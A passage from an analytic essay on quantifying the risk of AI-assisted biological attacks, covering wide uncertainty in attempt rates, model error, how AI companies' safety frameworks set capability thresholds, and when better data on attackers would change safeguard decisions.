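| Willingness, per million per year | 0.03 to 3 | 37% | 380-fold |
| Deaths in an epidemic | 100,000 to 10 million | 37% | 380-fold |
| Capable biologists | 2,000 to 66,000 | 22% | 780-fold |
| Chance that a release causes an epidemic | 10% to 40% | 3% | 1,600-fold |

Even perfect knowledge of willingness would leave a 380-fold range. The reviewers of Righetti's model also became less certain with each step. Their typical interval spanned about one order of magnitude for the number of capable people, two for the chance of an epidemic and three for deaths.

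With ranges this wide, a figure such as 0.15% is falsely precise. "Between one in 5,000 and one in 70 a year" describes the same result better and makes clear that Righetti's 0.15% and the reviewers' 0.1% are practically the same estimate. Replacing the numbers with words would not help, since "very low" can mean one in a hundred to one reader and one in a million to another. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, SaferAI sensibly published its detailed figures so that experts could find exactly where they disagree, but recommended against basing decisions on the exact numbers yet.

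### An uncertain rate and the chance of any attack

For a given average number of attacks, uncertainty about the rate lowers the chance of at least one attack. Suppose an analyst expects one successful attack next year. If the analyst is sure the rate is one a year, the Poisson model gives a 63% chance of at least one attack. If the analyst instead thinks there is a 10% chance the rate is ten a year and a 90% chance it is zero, the average is still one, but the chance of at least one attack is only about 10%. The middle row of the table uses a gamma distribution for the rate.

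| What the analyst believes about the rate | Average attacks | Chance of at least one | Chance of five or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly 1 a year | 1 | 63% | 0.4% |
| Gamma distribution with *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.5 | 1 | 42% | 5% |
| 10 a year with probability 10%, otherwise zero | 1 | 10% | 10% |

The average is the same in each row, but in the lower rows more of it comes from years with many attacks. If every attack does the same harm, expected harm is also the same. But five outbreaks in one year might do more than five times the harm of one, because they would all draw on the same hospitals, laboratories and vaccines. A health system that can handle four outbreaks a year would almost always cope in the first case but would have a 10% chance of being overwhelmed in the last.

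The same arithmetic applies when attacks come in waves, but the two cases differ over longer periods. If the analyst is unsure about a fixed rate, the chance of any attack in ten years is still 10%. If each year has its own 10% chance of a wave, perhaps because a new method attracts imitators, the chance over ten years is 65%. An analyst who reports the chance of at least one attack should therefore say whether the uncertainty is about a fixed rate or about when the next wave will come.

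None of this matters much when the expected number of attacks is far below one, as it is in Righetti's model.

### Errors in the model itself

All these calculations assume that the model is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is really the probability of a catastrophe *given* that the argument behind it is correct. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then:

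P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe in that case, the overall risk is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

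A one-in-a-thousand chance of error is an optimistic assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. They also cite a sample of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

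Ord and colleagues distinguish errors of theory, model and calculation. An estimate of attacker numbers can contain all three. The theory may wrongly treat attacks as independent, the model may leave out an important group, such as insiders, and the analyst may divide by the wrong number of person-years, as Righetti seems to have done for presidential assassination plots.

Model error matters most for very small estimates. If a terrorist group must pass 20 steps to carry out a nuclear attack, and each is a coin toss, its chance of success is about one in a million. If there is a 1% chance that this model is badly wrong, and the group would then have a 1% chance of success, the overall chance rises a hundredfold, to about one in 10,000. Righetti's larger estimate of 0.15% a year is less sensitive. If there is a 10% chance that the model is wrong, and the true risk is then 1% a year, the estimate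 rises only to 0.24%.

Ord and colleagues accept the objection that an error in an ordinary probability could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower. But they argue that an estimate of one in a billion can rise far more than it can fall. They also recommend looking for independent arguments, since two are less likely to both fail than one is to fail alone. A survey of people who have already read the analyst's numbers gives little of this protection.

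Assumptions about safeguards can be wrong too. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk of its models helping people make known chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". The rating relied partly on classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous answers. But according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the human feedback platforms where contractors talk to Anthropic's models, and about 50,000 people had access. Anthropic later made its assessment of this risk less favourable, but still rated it no higher than "low", according to a cybersecurity blogger's review, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

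An attempt rate helps in judging how serious such a gap is. At Righetti's rate for graduates, 50,000 people would make about 0.0014 attempts in eleven months, or about a one-in-700 chance of even one attempt. This estimate would be too low if malicious people took the work to get unfiltered access, or if contractors sold their access.

### Thresholds in company and government frameworks

AI companies publish frameworks that set the threshold at which a model needs stronger safeguards. A framework could base this threshold on expected harm, which depends on the attempt rate, or on the model's capabilities alone.

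OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Righetti argues that the AI scenario meets this definition, because 12,000 additional deaths a year, valued at $8.75 million each, come to about $100 billion. Using means instead of medians would raise the figure to roughly $400 billion to $600 billion.

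The comparison is loose, however, because OpenAI's definition describes the size of an outcome, while Righetti's figure is a yearly average that already accounts for the small chance of an attack. Every epidemic in Righetti's model kills more than 10,000 people and so would count as severe harm, however rare such epidemics are. Righetti's dollar figure also measures the value placed on lives, not economic damage.

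OpenAI's framework defines its biology threshold by capability. A model reaches the "High" level if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. The framework describes the associated risk as a greater "likelihood and frequency" of terrorist attacks, but gives no number for either.

The 2026 frameworks are similar. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May to meet legal requirements, covers the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. In it, OpenAI says it estimates both the severity and probability of harm. Estimating the probability of an attack requires at least an implicit attempt rate, but the framework's risk tiers describe only what a model can do.

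The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July also starts from capabilities. For models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use such weapons, it recommends that developers show that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. If this phrase means a relative increase, the original attempt rate largely cancels out, and a developer could fail the test by tripling a negligible risk. If it means an absolute increase, the developer needs to estimate the attempt rate.

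The February risk report comes closest to using one. In it, Anthropic argued that a biological attack could do so much damage that the expected harm is substantial even if the "overall rate of attempts is relatively small". The report cites Righetti's work but gives no rate of its own, so readers can't tell how small the rate could be before the expected harm stops being substantial. On Righetti's figures, a released virus kills 500,000 people on average. One release per century would mean 5,000 expected deaths a year, and one every million years would mean 0.5.

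*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve companies' frameworks and found that none scored above 25% for defining how much risk the company would accept. Many frameworks used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Stelling and colleagues want companies to state a maximum probability and severity of harm, because otherwise a company sets its tolerance implicitly through the safeguards it chooses. Several of these researchers also worked on SaferAI's cyber models, whose developers similarly argue for thresholds based on expected harm.

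Governments already combine likelihood and impact in some risk assessments. Britain's National Risk Register, for example, places threats on a grid of likelihood against impact. Righetti found that the AI scenario would move epidemic terrorism into a more worrying part of the grid, but where exactly it falls depends on the assumed attempt rate.

The best argument for capability thresholds is that a company can test a model before release, but nobody can measure how many people will misuse the model. A company that wanted to release a model could choose a low attempt rate from the plausible range. However, setting a capability threshold still requires an assumption about the number of attackers. Suppose a government will accept 1,000 additional expected deaths a year from graduates whom AI makes capable of an attack. The table uses Righetti's other figures to show how much AI could raise graduates'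 success rate in the laboratory without exceeding that limit.

| Graduates' willingness, per million per year | Additional capable graduates allowed | Allowed rise in laboratory success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 670,000 | 13 percentage points |
| 0.03 | 67,000 | 1.3 percentage points |
| 0.3 | 6,700 | 0.13 percentage points |

Righetti's scenario of a ten-point rise passes in the first row and fails in the other two. A trial the size of Active Site's could not reliably detect a rise of 1.3 points. A reasonable approach is to use expected harm to set a capability threshold, publish the assumed attempt rate, and then test models for that capability.

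### Acting without a reliable rate

A decision-maker who wants to prevent as many deaths as possible should act on the mean, because the median ignores how bad the worst outcomes are. The main objection is that a few extreme assumptions can dominate the mean. Recalculating the mean without the top 1% of outcomes is a useful check, because if the decision changes, it depends on the most speculative part of the model.

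If the risk is acceptable even at the highest plausible attempt rate, nobody needs to estimate the true rate, so a pessimistic bound is enough. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues uses cautious assumptions throughout, because an AI developer has to show that expected harm stays below a fixed limit. They also warn that excessive caution risks "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily.

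An analyst who wants a 95% upper bound on a risk should calculate it for the final result, not for each factor, because cautious estimates compound when multiplied. Suppose a risk is the product of three independent factors, each with a 100-fold 90% interval. Setting all three to the top of their intervals gives a result 1,000 times the median, but the top of the 90% interval for the product is only about 54 times the median. The chance that the product exceeds 1,000 times the median is about 0.2%.

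Some measures, such as faster outbreak detection and better vaccines, would be useful even if nobody ever attempted an attack, because they also protect against natural epidemics. For other safeguards, the attempt rate matters when deciding whether to pay for them, but not when choosing between two that cost the same and work against the same attackers. One that halves the probability that an attack succeeds is better than one that cuts it by a third, whether there is one attempt a year or one a century.

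### Which new data would change a decision

An analyst can work out the attempt rate at which a decision would change without estimating the actual rate exactly. Suppose a safeguard would prevent half of the 12,000 deaths that AI adds in Righetti's scenario. At $8.75 million per life, it would be worth about $52 billion a year. The table shows how low willingness to attack could be, as a share of Righetti's rates, before the safeguard cost more than it was worth. The safeguard costs are invented.

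| Yearly cost of the safeguard | Willingness at which it breaks even |
|---|---|
| $100 million | 0.2% of Righetti's rates |
| $1 billion | 2% |
| $10 billion | 19% |
| $50 billion | 95% |

The cheapest safeguard is worth buying even if Righetti's rates are several hundred times too high, so more research on attackers probably wouldn't change the decision to buy it. But even a small error in the rates could change the decision about the most expensive safeguard.

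The same reasoning shows how much new information is worth. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 billion a year. It prevents $100 billion of harm if attackers are numerous, which has a 20% chance, and $1 billion if they are rare, which has an 80% chance. The average benefit is $20.8 billion, so a government with no further information should buy the safeguard, for an average net gain of $10.8 billion. A government that knew the true rate would buy it only when attackers were numerous, for an average net gain of $18 billion (20% of $90 billion). Knowing the true rate is therefore worth the difference, $7.2 billion a year. If the safeguard cost $500 million, the government should buy it in either case, so the information would be worth nothing.

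Waiting to see whether attempts increase would not help much. Righetti's rates imply about 2.6 attempts a year without AI and 5.2 with it. If the authorities detected one in five, they would find about three cases in five years if nothing had changed and about five if attempts had doubled. Chance alone could easily produce that difference, and five years is a long time to wait when AI companies release new models every few months.

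A confidential count of past cases involving trained biologists would be more useful. At the top of Righetti's range, 150,000 biologists would have made about 13 attempts in 30 years, compared with about one at the central rate and 0.1 at the bottom. If the authorities could detect one attempt in five and had found none, the top of the range would look doubtful, because the chance of finding none at that rate is only 7%. The chance is 76% at the central rate and 97% at the bottom, so the count would hardly distinguish between them.

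Even so, ruling out the top of the range could change how governments divide their spending. If AI is available and willingness to attack doesn't change, biologists account for 84% of the risk at the highest rate, 35% at the central rate and 5% at the lowest. The highest rate would justify spending most of the money on screening laboratory staff, while the lowest would justify spending most of it on safeguards that keep AI from helping novices.
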